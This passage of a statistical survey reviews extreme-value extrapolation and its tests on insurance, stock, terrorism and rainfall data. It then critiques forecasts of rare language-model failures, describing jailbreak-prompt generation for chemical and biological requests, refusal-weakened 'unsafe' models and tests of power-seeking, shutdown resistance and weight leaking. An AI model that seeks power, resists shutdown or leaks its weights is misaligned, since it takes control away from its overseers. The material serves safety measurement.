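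With 5,000 draws, counting returns an estimate of zero in 99.5% of samples. Weissman's formula with k = 100 gives a probability that is typically 2.4 times too high, and chance error multiplies or divides it by up to about 7. The estimate is within a factor of ten of the truth in about 95% of samples. Counting would need about three million draws to do as well, because with fewer draws too many samples contain no events.

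A forecast may only need to get the order of magnitude right. A developer deciding whether a failure will happen once or a thousand times in a deployment can use an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three. Counting also works only for fairly common events with so few prompts. With 5,000 prompts, the estimate for a one-in-100 event has an error of about 28% each way, and a one-in-10,000 event usually doesn't appear.

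The bias keeps growing farther into the tail. For a one-in-a-billion probability under the same distribution, the Weissman estimate from 5,000 draws with k = 100 is typically eight times too high. This error is on the cautious side, but a different slowly varying factor could make the estimate too low.

The choice of distribution family can matter even more than the estimator. Ahn and colleagues describe a data set with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. The probability of exceeding 16.3 is about four in a million under a fitted normal distribution and about 1,000 times higher under a fitted generalised Pareto distribution.

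### Coverage beyond the simulated range

Deuber and colleagues compared sample quantiles with extrapolated ones, averaging each over 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations from a Fréchet distribution with γ = 1/3. They extrapolated from the level that 10% of draws exceed. When fewer than one observation per sample was expected to exceed the quantile (np < 1), the sample quantiles were strongly biased and the extrapolated ones were nearly unbiased.

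Estimates can be accurate on average while their intervals miss the true value too often. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) reports how often 95% intervals contained the true average loss beyond the level that 0.2% of draws exceed. With 50,000 observations, coverage was nearly right for most of the distributions tested, but for one Burr distribution the intervals contained the true value only 73% of the time. About 100 observations lie beyond that level at this sample size, so the low coverage occurred without extrapolation past the data.

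Coverage simulations for extreme quantiles and tail probabilities also do not extrapolate far beyond the sample. Litvinova and Silvapulle, for instance, tested intervals for a tail probability of 0.0005 with samples of 1,000, which have on average half an observation beyond the level.

The biases found earlier for the tail 1/(1 + x²) can be used to approximate coverage for more distant targets. With 5,000 observations and a one-in-a-billion target, a 95% interval contains the true level about 90% of the time at k = 360, but less than 20% of the time at k = 1,000. An interval can therefore have good coverage in simulations with targets near the edge of the sample and poor coverage for more distant targets, even when it uses the same share of the data.

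### Tails with a ceiling

Beirlant and colleagues simulated power-law tails with and without truncation. They drew 1,000 samples of 400 observations from two Pareto distributions and from the distribution with tail probability 1/(1 + x²). They used three versions of each distribution: truncated at its original 90th percentile, truncated at its original 99th percentile, and untruncated. They estimated the level that one draw in 500 exceeds.

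The estimator that allows for a ceiling gave accurate quantiles at large k, where it could use most of the sample. At small k its estimates became erratic when the ceiling was low. It still performed reasonably when the true distribution had no ceiling. For the tail 1/(1 + x²), it was better than Weissman's formula and slightly worse than an estimator that also allows γ to be zero or negative.

Weissman's formula was plotted only for the unbounded tails, but its error in the other cases is easy to calculate for a Pareto law with γ = 0.5. The table uses k = 40 and the population values of the threshold and the Hill estimate.

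| Position of the ceiling | Ceiling | Estimated one-in-500 level, relative to the true level | Estimated one-in-a-billion level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 3.2 | 28% too high | 32 |
| 99th percentile | 10 | 46% too high | 3,300 |

The higher ceiling causes the larger error. The low ceiling reduces the Hill estimate to 0.14, so the extrapolated quantiles grow more slowly as the tail probability shrinks. With the high ceiling, the Hill estimate is still 0.38, and the fitted line rises to more than 300 times the ceiling.

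Beirlant and colleagues prove that when the ceiling is too far away to affect the sample, the estimator that allows for a ceiling converges only for levels that more and more observations exceed as the sample grows. They advise against using it far beyond the data if the plot of the tail looks straight.

### Neural networks

In Weissman's formula, the logarithm of the quantile increases linearly with log d. Allouche, Girard and Gobet (2025), in *Estimation of extreme quantiles from heavy-tailed distributions with neural networks*, add a correction to this linear relationship, which a neural network learns. The network has one hidden layer of 2 to 10 neurons and takes log d and log(n/k) as inputs. They train it on log-ratios between observed values, using many values of k at once. They derive the form of the correction by extending the second-order condition to higher orders, so it can follow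 tails that approach a power law in a more complicated way.

For the test, they drew 500 samples of 500 observations from each distribution and again estimated the level that one draw in 1,000 exceeds. Five of the distributions were Burr distributions with γ = 1, the kind on which every estimator in the earlier study had failed. The next table gives the median squared relative error for these five.

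| ρ | Neural network | Refined | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/8 | 0.31 | 0.86 | over 1 |
| −1/4 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| −1/2 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The network was the most accurate in three of the five cases, including the two hardest. Its errors were still large, since a median squared error of 0.31 means that half of the estimates were off by more than 56%. The median also makes the errors look smaller than the average used in the earlier study would, because it is not affected by the size of the worst errors.

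Allouche, Girard and Gobet prove that a network of this form can approximate the true log quantile closely, with an error that shrinks as p does. Their result concerns the best possible network for a given tail and doesn't bound the error of one trained on 500 observations. Their construction makes the learned correction level off far from the data, so the estimate becomes a power law again. The effect of an error in the network's tail index then grows with log d, exactly as it does for an error in the Hill estimate.

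*Learning extreme expected shortfall and conditional tail moments with neural networks* (2025) extends the approach to the average loss beyond an extreme quantile. It reports much better accuracy than competing methods and says the starting level is easier to choose. *Modern extreme value statistics for Utopian extremes* (2023) describes a network trained to estimate an extreme quantile directly from a data set. Its training penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which suits forecasts of rare harm. However, the researcher has to choose the distributions behind the training data, so the network's accuracy on real scores depends on whether the tail of those scores resembles the tail of one of the chosen distributions.

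Newer comparisons do not use more extreme targets. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of reduced-bias extreme risk measures from heavy-tailed distributions* proposes a more flexible version of the generalised Pareto distribution and estimates its parameters with a simulation-based Bayesian method. Its supplementary material compares five estimators, again with 500 observations and a target of one in 1,000.

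## Tests on insurance, financial and other recorded data

Nobody knows the true extreme quantiles of insurance claims or stock returns, so a test on recorded data has to compare the estimate with something else. The simplest comparison is with the largest observation in the sample, but this is a weak test because the largest value varies so much between samples. Another test is to forecast a level and count how many later observations exceed it. This works well if the forecast implies about ten exceedances. A correct forecast then gives between 4 and 17 in more than 95% of tests, while one that understates the risk threefold gives about 30. The test works poorly if the forecast implies only 0.05 exceedances, because the chance of observing none is 95% if the forecast is correct and still 86% if it understates the risk threefold. The strongest test is to fit the tail to a small part of a record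 and check it against a much larger part that the forecaster has not seen.

### The Secura claims

Allouche and colleagues applied their eight estimators to the Secura data, 371 Belgian car insurance claims from 1998 to 2001, each for at least 1.2 million euros. They estimated the claim size that one claim in 371 exceeds and compared it with the largest claim in the data, 7.9 million euros. Since np is 1, the extrapolation ratio d equals k.

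| Estimator | k | Tail index | Estimated level, million euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Weissman | 177 | 0.3445 | 11.8 |
| Refined | 210 (69 for the index) | 0.2801 | 8.3 |
| Corrected | 203 | 0.2469 | 8.2 |
| Five index-only corrections | 190–202 | 0.247–0.250 | 7.1 |

The original estimate is 42% higher than the refined one, and nearly all of the difference comes from the tail index. With the original threshold of 1.98 million euros and the refined index, Weissman's formula gives 1.98 · 177^0.2801, or 8.4 million. The change of threshold accounts for only the remaining 0.1 million of the difference. The original index is probably too high because it is computed from almost half of the sample, while the refined index is computed from the 69 largest claims.

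The paper gives the original Hill estimate as 0.3445 in its table but 0.3345 in its text, and the table is probably right. Dividing each estimated level by d^γ̂ recovers the threshold used to compute it. For one of the index-only corrections at k = 199, this threshold is 1.91 million euros. If the data follow a power law with an index near 0.34, the threshold at k = 177 should be about 1.98 million. An index of 0.3445 gives this value, while 0.3345 gives 2.08 million.

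The 95% interval for the refined estimate runs from 5.4 to 11.2 million euros, which excludes the original estimate. But this interval is symmetric on the raw scale. An interval symmetric on the log scale would run from 5.8 to 11.8 million euros and just include the original estimate.

Allouche and colleagues consider the refined and corrected estimates the most plausible, partly because they are the closest to the largest claim. That closeness is weak evidence, because an estimator that returned the sample maximum would match it perfectly, and because the maximum varies widely between samples. With γ = 0.28, the largest of 371 claims lies between 0.7 and 2.8 times the one-in-371 level in 95% of samples. A maximum of 7.9 million is therefore compatible with a true level from 2.8 to 11.4 million.

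The maximum is some evidence against the original estimate. If that fit were exact, all 371 claims would stay below 7.9 million only about 4% of the time, compared with 30% for the refined fit. The maximum doesn't help in choosing between 8.3 and 7.1 million, so for that Allouche and colleagues rely on an earlier analysis, which put the one-in-200 level at 7.2 million and the one-in-1,000 level at 10.9 million. The one-in-371 level should lie between the two, which rules out both 7.1 and 11.8 million if the earlier estimates are accurate. However, those estimates come from the same 371 claims.

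### Counting losses beyond the forecast

Stock returns allow a better test, because each trading day adds a new return. A backtest applies a forecasting method to past data, using only what was available at each date, and counts how often losses exceed the forecast.

Danielsson and de Vries (2000), in *Value-at-Risk and Extreme Returns*, backtested Weissman's formula on seven US stocks. For each of 1,000 trading days between January 1993 and December 1996, they fitted the tail of the losses over the previous 1,500 days and forecast the levels that the next day's loss would exceed with various probabilities. They did this for 500 randomly weighted portfolios and averaged the numbers of exceedances. They also tested historical simulation, which uses the sample quantile, and RiskMetrics, J. P. Morgan's method, which assumes a normal distribution and frequently updates its volatility estimate.

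| Daily chance of exceeding the level | Exceedances implied | Weissman | Historical simulation | RiskMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 43.1 | 43.2 | 52.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 16.3 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 4.85 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 0.005% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 |

RiskMetrics was the best method at 5%, but it had about five times too many exceedances at 0.1% and 30 times too many at 0.005%. This is good evidence that these returns don't have a normal tail.

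The evidence for Weissman's extrapolation is weaker than it looks in the last two rows. Down to 0.1%, historical simulation did about as well. Weissman's formula is clearly better only at probabilities too small for the sample quantile to estimate, and there the counts are tiny. An average of 0.06 per portfolio is about 30 exceedances across all 500 portfolios. The portfolios all hold the same seven stocks over the same 1,000 days, so they are far from 500 separate tests, and all 30 exceedances could come from one or two bad days. The test covers four years, while a loss with a daily probability of 0.005% should happen once in 77 years.

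Those four years were also quiet. The S&P 500's largest one-day loss between 1990 and 1996 was 3.7%, compared with 23% in the crash of October 1987. The backtest is therefore weak evidence of how the forecasts would do in a crash. Danielsson and de Vries could not test forecasts of ten-day losses, because 1,000 separate ten-day periods would take 10,000 trading days.

A later backtest by Auer supports the more cautious reading. Historical simulation performed about as well as methods from extreme value theory, and occasionally better. Auer concludes that calls to replace historical simulation may be premature.

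In *Tail expectile-VaR estimation in the semiparametric Generalized Pareto model*, Abbas, Daouia and colleagues (2025) compare Weissman-type forecasts with forecasts from the generalised Pareto distribution, another extreme value method. They forecast the next day's risk for Netflix, Walmart, American Express and Bitcoin, again from windows of 1,500 days. Their risk measure is the expectile, which depends on the size of large losses as well as their frequency. They first remove changes in volatility with a time series model and then extrapolate the tail of what is left. For data that include both profits and losses, they report that the generalised Pareto forecasts beat the Weissman-type ones. One likely reason is that Weissman's formula, unlike the generalised Pareto distribution, depends on where zero lies.

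### The probability of another September 11

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013), Clauset and Woodard used a power-law tail to estimate how likely an attack as deadly as that of September 11, 2001 was, given the other attacks on record. Their main database lists 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They removed the September 11 attack, which killed 2,749 people in New York by their count, and fitted the tail to the remaining attacks, the largest of which killed about 500 people.

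The simplest version of their calculation is the tail-probability estimator. A total of 994 attacks killed at least ten people, and the tail index is about 0.71, so 1/γ̂ is 1.4. The estimated probability that an attack kills at least 2,749 people is

(994/13,274) · (2,749/10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.000029.

Over 13,274 attacks this implies 0.38 such events, or a 32% chance of at least one. The extrapolation ratio is about 2,600.

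For their main estimates, Clauset and Woodard used the bootstrap and several tail models.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Power law, second database | 53% | 12–85% |

The first interval spans a factor of 1.5 either way in the expected number of attacks, which is what the variance formula gives for k = 994. Estimating the threshold as well widens the interval to a factor of about 2.3 either way, from 0.2 to 1.1 expected attacks.

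Changing the model shifts the estimate by more than the first interval allows for. The lognormal interval does not overlap with the first, although a likelihood ratio test could not distinguish the two models on these data. The choice of threshold can matter just as much. For attacks in economically developed countries, the power law gives a 3% chance when the threshold is estimated from the data and a 23% chance when it is fixed at ten deaths.

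Clauset and Woodard conclude that the September 11 attack was not a statistical outlier, which they define as an event with a probability below about 1%. That conclusion is much more reliable than any one of the five estimates, because all five are far above 1%.

Even the intervals may be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, ran the same algorithm on simulated data in six set-ups. The nominal 90% intervals had about the right coverage in four set-ups, but in the other two they contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of these two, the data came from a generalised Pareto distribution, and the algorithm tended to choose too low a threshold and too heavy a tail. Paddock (2013), in the accompanying *Editorial*, notes that discussants also questioned whether attacks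 are independent draws from a single distribution.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021. If the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year, the chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11 was 46% under the power law and 19% under the lognormal. Under the power law, the chance was 12% with 400 attacks a year and 94% with 10,000, so the forecast depends heavily on the number of attacks, which the tail fit does not estimate. The outcome could hardly test the tail, because a decade of 2,000 attacks a year without such an event has a probability of 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal.

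### Betting on the largest observations

A forecaster with only one record must judge extrapolation from that sample. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2025), in *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing*, propose doing this with a betting game on the largest observations.

The game goes through the K largest observations from smallest to largest, alongside a sample generated by the fitted model and sorted in the same way. Before each step, a gambler bets on whether the model's next value will be above or below the observed one. Each bet is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by (1 + bet × error). The first bet is zero, and later bets favour the direction of the earlier errors.

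If the model is right, the errors average zero given what came before, and no betting strategy can make money on average. The gambler's wealth is then a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its current value. The chance that it ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most one in 20, so the model can be rejected at the 5% level if wealth gets that high. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger use the game less formally. They fit the tail above several thresholds and prefer the threshold that leaves the gambler with the least money.

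Weissman extrapolation was used in the EVA2025 Data Challenge, a rainfall forecasting competition with a hold-out test. The organisers had 50 runs of a climate model, each covering 165 years of daily rainfall, and gave competitors four of them. Competitors had to estimate how often each of three extreme events occurs per run across all 50. Two of the events never happened in the four runs, and the third happened once.

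De Vilmarest and Wintenberger won the game with a simple model that adjusts for the season and then fits an exponential tail above a high threshold. The model is closely related to Weissman's formula, though not the same, because the logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential tail. The same game could therefore be used to test a Weissman fit on the logarithms of the data.

For one event the game clearly favoured the threshold that 0.05% of days exceed, which left only about 120 days for the fit. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger used the same threshold for another event, where the choice hardly affected the gambler's wealth. For the remaining event, heavy rain at all 25 locations on the same day, the game favoured much lower thresholds, exceeded by 0.5% or 10% of days. They distrusted this result and used a plot of observed against fitted quantiles to choose a threshold exceeded by 0.1%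 of days. Their estimate was 0.12 events per run, half the true frequency of 0.24. The two thresholds favoured by the game would have given 0.26 and 0.22.

They attribute the apparent underestimation of the extremes to the plot. The largest observation is on average higher than the quantile it is plotted against, so even a correct model can appear to underestimate. Comparing the Secura estimates with the largest claim has the same problem.

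The result is encouraging, but it rests on three events, and the game has little statistical power. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger used K = 3, which leaves only two real bets. If a model's errors are all half a unit in the same direction, even a gambler who always bets the right way needs 14 rounds to reject it at the 5% level. On the same scale, the thresholds for the three events were 1.7, 5 and 5.7. The preferred threshold can also change with K, and there is no rule for choosing K. The same observations are used for both fitting and testing. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger acknowledge these limits and credit part of their win to how they fitted their answers to the scoring.

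### How far the tests reach

None of these tests extrapolates very far. The next table gives np, the expected number of target events in a sample of the fitted size, and the extrapolation ratio. The ratio for stock losses assumes k = 50, typical of the values Danielsson and de Vries report for single stocks over ten years.

| Test | np | d |
|---|---|---|
| Secura claims, refined estimator | 1 | 210 |
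| Stock losses, rarest level | 0.075 | about 700 |
| Terrorist attacks | 0.4 | 2,600 |
| Rainfall at all 25 locations | 1 | 250 |
| One query in a billion, from 5,000 prompts with k = 100 | 0.000005 | 20 million |

Testing the forecast in the last row on recorded data would require a record that contains some one-in-a-billion events. Recording about ten of them would take ten billion observations, or 27 million years at one observation a day. The forecast also assumes that the distribution stays the same throughout, and few records meet that assumption even over decades. In the terrorism database, for example, the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006.

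## Hold-out tests on language models

Prompts are easy to generate, so forecasts for language models can be tested more rigorously than forecasts for floods or terrorist attacks. A developer can score 100 prompts, forecast the worst score among 90,000 others, and then score those to check the forecast. Jones and colleagues ran such tests on several of Anthropic's Claude models.

### A probability for every prompt

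Most safety tests record only whether each reply was harmful. If all 1,000 replies in a test are harmless, a tail fit has no large values to use. Jones and colleagues instead use each prompt's elicitation probability q, the chance that a fresh reply to that prompt shows the behaviour being tested. A prompt with q of one in a million and another with q of one in a hundred will usually both pass a single trial, although the second is 10,000 times more likely to fail.

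They measured q in three ways. The first is to write one sentence that contains the harmful answer and compute the probability that the model replies with exactly that sentence. This takes the least compute, a single pass through the model, but ignores every other wording of the answer. The second is to compute the probability of only the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This gives higher values but assumes an attacker who can write the start of the model's reply. The third is to sample many replies and count those that contain the key word. This is closest to the real risk but takes much more compute.

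### The Gumbel-tail method

The forecast uses the elicitation score ψ = −log(−log q), which has no upper limit. For n evaluation prompts and a planned deployment of N prompts, the calculation is as follows.

1. Compute ψ for every evaluation prompt and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Estimate the share of prompts that exceed the i-th highest score as i/(n + 1).
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative.
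4. Find the score that one prompt in N exceeds by setting log S to −log N, which gives Q(N) = −(log N + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back to a probability, q = exp(−e^(−Q)).

The original paper prints the formula in step 4 with the wrong sign for b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) correct it in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They also inferred the rule in step 2 from the original paper's plots, because its text does not state the rule.

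The name comes from the Gumbel distribution, one of the three types of limit that the maximum of a large sample can have. Jones and colleagues use an analogy to explain why it should apply here. A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the computation spent on training it. Searching N prompts for the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation, so −log q for the worst prompt might fall as a power of N.

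The Gumbel limit alone does not guarantee a straight line. Maxima of normal samples also approach a Gumbel distribution, but the log survival function of a normal variable keeps bending downwards. Whether the line stays straight over several tenfold steps therefore has to be tested empirically.

### The same forecast in Weissman's terms

Jones and colleagues do not present their method as a version of Weissman's, but the connection follows from taking the exponential of the score. Define

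Z = e^ψ = 1/(−log q).

| Elicitation probability q | Score ψ | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | −2.63 | 0.072 |
| 0.01 | −1.53 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99.5 |

If log S(ψ) = aψ + b in the tail, then

P(Z > z) = P(ψ > log z) = e^b · z^a.

This is a power law in z, with tail index γ = −1/a. Taking the exponential of the forecast in step 4 gives a quantile of Z equal to (e^b · N)^γ. Suppose the line passes exactly through the threshold u, the level of Z that a share k/n of the prompts exceeds. Then e^b is (k/n) · u^(1/γ), and the forecast becomes

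u · (kN/n)^γ = u · d^γ.

That is Weissman's formula for Z with a target probability of 1/N. Assuming a straight line in ψ is the same as assuming a power law in Z, so the Gumbel-tail method is a Weissman-type extrapolation with k = 10. Taking the exponential also means that the choice of zero point for ψ doesn't affect the tail index, because adding a constant to every ψ only multiplies every Z by a constant.

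### The cost of a regression slope

Weissman's line passes through the threshold and takes its slope from the Hill estimator, while the Gumbel-tail line passes through the centre of the ten points and takes its slope from least squares. Under an exact power law, the Hill estimate of γ has a variance of γ²/k. *RANK-1/2* (Gabaix and Ibragimov, 2009) proves that an estimate from a regression slope has a variance of about 2γ²/k, whether one regresses the log ranks on the log sizes or the reverse. With k = 10, the standard error is about 32% of γ for Hill and 45% for the regression, although large-sample formulas are only rough guides at ten observations.

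Aban and Meerschaert prove that a regression that allows for the correlation between sorted observations is a version of Hill's estimator. They also prove that when the tail is exactly Pareto, no other unbiased estimator based on the same observations has a smaller variance.

Sorted points also tend to look straight. In simulations by Gabaix and Ibragimov with 50 Pareto observations, ordinary regression gave an average standard error of 0.024 for the slope, but the slope's actual standard deviation across samples was 0.185. Ten scores that lie close to a line are therefore weak evidence that the slope is accurate.

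The regression line is also too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum trace this to two choices. The rule i/(n + 1) makes the highest scores look less rare than they are, on average, on the log scale. Regressing log survival on the score also makes the forecast rise faster with N than regressing the score on log survival would. On a perfectly straight tail, a forecast for 100 times as many prompts as the evaluation set matches, on average, the expected highest score among 460 times as many.

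They also calculate the mean squared error of a forecast from 44 prompts to 891, in units of γ². It is 10.4 for the Gumbel-tail method and 5.5 for a forecast that uses the same ten scores but a Hill-type slope. Randomness in the highest of the 891 scores accounts for 1.6 of each figure, and no method could remove it.

### Three deployment risks

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, which need different calculations.

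The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the N deployment prompts. Its forecast is an extreme quantile, the level that one prompt in N exceeds.

The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen value, such as 0.5. Forecasting it means estimating the tail probability at a fixed level, rather than the quantile at a fixed tail probability. For a value of 0.5, the level is Z = 1/(−log 0.5), or about 1.44.

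The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the N prompts once:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_N).

When the individual probabilities are small, the aggregate risk is close to 1 − exp(−(q₁ + … + q_N)), so it depends on a sum over the whole distribution. A million prompts with q of one in a million each give an aggregate risk of 63%. Jones and colleagues simulate the sum by drawing N random values of q, using the observed distribution for ordinary prompts and the fitted line for the top 1/n.

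### The misuse tests

The main tests use requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract the answer. Jones and colleagues removed prompts that already contained the key word, then measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

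The test of worst-query risk used prompts split into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Both sets came from the same generator, so the assumption that evaluation prompts resemble deployment prompts held by design.

The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores. This makes −log q, and hence Z, lognormal, so the test again compares a power law with a lognormal tail. The comparison does not isolate the effect of tail shape, because ordinary prompts largely determine the baseline's fit, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores. A lognormal fitted to the highest scores might have done better.

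Across all settings, the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk had a mean absolute base-10 log error of 1.7 (a factor of about 50), against 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the lognormal forecasts. The next table gives the mean log error for some of the settings.

| Method and evaluation size | 10,000 deployment prompts | 50,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail, 100 prompts | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
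| Gumbel-tail, 1,000 prompts | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Lognormal, 100 prompts | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| Lognormal, 1,000 prompts | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

More evaluation prompts help the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline. With 100 prompts, the ten highest scores are the top tenth of the sample, which may be too far from the tail. The method then does only about as well as the lognormal in forecasts to 10,000 and 50,000 prompts. Its error drops at 90,000, which is odd because longer forecasts should be harder. At that size, each topic allows only one split per model, and the key-word filter may have left some topics with too few prompts to include.

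The Gumbel-tail forecast errors varied widely around their average of 1.7 orders of magnitude. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, Jones and colleagues report that 86% were within a factor of ten.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the actual risk in 34% of forecasts and the lognormal method in 72%. Jones and colleagues compare both rates with 50%, which is the rate for a perfect forecast of the median, but neither method forecasts the median. The Gumbel-tail method forecasts the one-in-N level, which at least one of N prompts has a 63% chance of exceeding, so a perfect forecast would be too low 63% of the time. The lognormal method forecasts the expected maximum, and a perfect forecast of that would be too low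 about 43% of the time. Both methods therefore miss their benchmarks by about 29 percentage points, with the Gumbel-tail method erring high and the lognormal method erring low. Erring high is safer, and Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis predicts it for a straight tail, though on toxic prompts from real users they found that the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

### Frequency and aggregate risk

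To forecast behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the key-word probabilities and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each topic and made forecasts only where fewer than one prompt in n crossed the threshold. The Gumbel-tail method's mean log error fell from 0.84 with 100 evaluation prompts to 0.76 with 1,000. The lognormal method's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0, so its typical forecast was wrong by a factor of several thousand.

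This is strong evidence against the lognormal fit, but weaker evidence for the straight line. Log error is defined only when the true frequency is above zero, and with about 100,000 prompts per topic, the smallest measurable frequency is about one in 100,000. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the true values therefore had to lie between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Someone who knew this range could have guessed one in 10,000 every time and never been off by more than a factor of ten. The Gumbel-tail method, which did not use this range, was off by a factor of six on average.

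Averaging the log forecasts over all evaluation sets cut the method's error from 0.80 to 0.38. Much of the error therefore comes from chance in which prompts an evaluation set contains. A developer with only one evaluation set cannot reduce the error this way.

With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the mean log error for aggregate risk was 1.3 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.5 for the lognormal. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments of up to 500,000 prompts by drawing with replacement from the same pool of about 100,000. The larger deployments therefore repeat prompts and contain none rarer than the smaller ones could, which slightly understates the true risk.

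A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. It included only cases where no early prompt had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more. The mean log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the evaluation set. When the worst prompt crossed 0.5 only at deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time, but this figure does not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

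### Misaligned actions

In the second set of tests, which involved no attacker, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a particular job, such as sales or medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one of the two answers was to seek power, resist shutdown, or leak the model's weights or other important information. Here q is the probability that the model picks the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

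For single questions, the worst-query forecasts had a mean absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal forecasts. The mean log errors were 0.06 and 0.12, respectively. When no evaluation prompt had exceeded 0.5, the absolute errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller where forecasts are most needed. When Jones and colleagues combined random sets of ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well.

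The ceiling on probabilities accounts for at least part of the difference between a log error of 0.06 and the 1.7 in the misuse tests. If the highest q is already near 1, even a large error in ψ barely changes it. Behaviour frequency has no similar limit on error near the top. There, the Gumbel-tail method's mean log error was 1.05, somewhat worse than for misuse, and the lognormal's was 4.10.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts help a tester with a fixed budget choose between many attack prompts written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of settings, against 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They tended to be too high, more so the further they extrapolated, as Schwarzer and Niekum's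 bias formula implies.

### From 90,000 prompts to a billion

None of these tests forecast a deployment more than about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set. The longest extrapolation, from 100 prompts to 90,000, has an extrapolation ratio d of 9,000, which is about four tenfold steps beyond the threshold. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion takes seven tenfold steps.

Whether this is only slightly more extrapolation, as Jones and colleagues claim, depends on the risk in question. In an invented case with 1,000 evaluation prompts, the threshold for the top ten is an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the estimate of γ for Z is 0.2, with a regression standard error of about 0.09. The next table gives forecasts for three values of γ, with every line passing through the threshold.

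| γ | Worst of 90,000 prompts | Worst of a billion | Prompts with q above 0.5 | Failures in a billion replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.0015 | 0.10 | 1 in 57 trillion | 180 |
| 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.58 | 1 in 310 million | 2,400 |
| 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 1 in 3 million | 13,000 |

The last column counts expected failures from the top 1% of prompts when the model answers each prompt once.

For worst-query risk, the forecasts are closer together at a billion prompts than at 90,000 because the ceiling limits the higher ones. The aggregate figure is also fairly stable. At γ = 0.2, half of the expected failures come from prompts with q above about 1%, and one prompt in 23,000 has a q that high. A forecast of the total therefore depends mainly on a part of the tail that a hold-out set of 90,000 prompts can sample.

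The claim is weakest for behaviour frequency. An error of one standard error changes the estimated share of prompts with q above 0.5 by a factor of 100 in one direction and 180,000 in the other. A developer who wants to know how many prompts in a billion queries will reliably break the model would get an answer anywhere from almost certainly none to several hundred.

The bias of the regression line also grows. By Schwarzer and Niekum's formula, a forecast of the highest score among a billion prompts, made from 1,000 prompts, would on average equal the highest score expected among about 86 billion, even if the tail were perfectly straight. One can correct this bias, but no hold-out test has checked whether the tail stays straight from a million prompts to a billion.

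### Measuring elicitation probabilities with fewer samples

The method's dependence on fixed sentences and key words comes from the cost of sampling. If harmful replies to a prompt occur once in 10,000 tries, one needs tens of thousands of replies to measure q with any accuracy. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with importance sampling. They draw replies from an unsafe version of the model, in which harm is common, and correct for the difference:

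q̂ = average of h(x) · P(x)/P′(x).

Here x is a reply from the unsafe version, h(x) is 1 if a judge model rates it harmful and 0 otherwise, and P and P′ are its probabilities under the original and unsafe versions. A harmful reply that the unsafe version produces 1,000 times more often than the original has a weight of 1/1,000.

The unsafe version must make harmful replies common while staying close enough to the original that the weights don't vary too much. Angell and colleagues build it by weakening the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. They tune the strength of this change on a subset of the prompts, and can mix in the original model or switch back to it partway through a reply.

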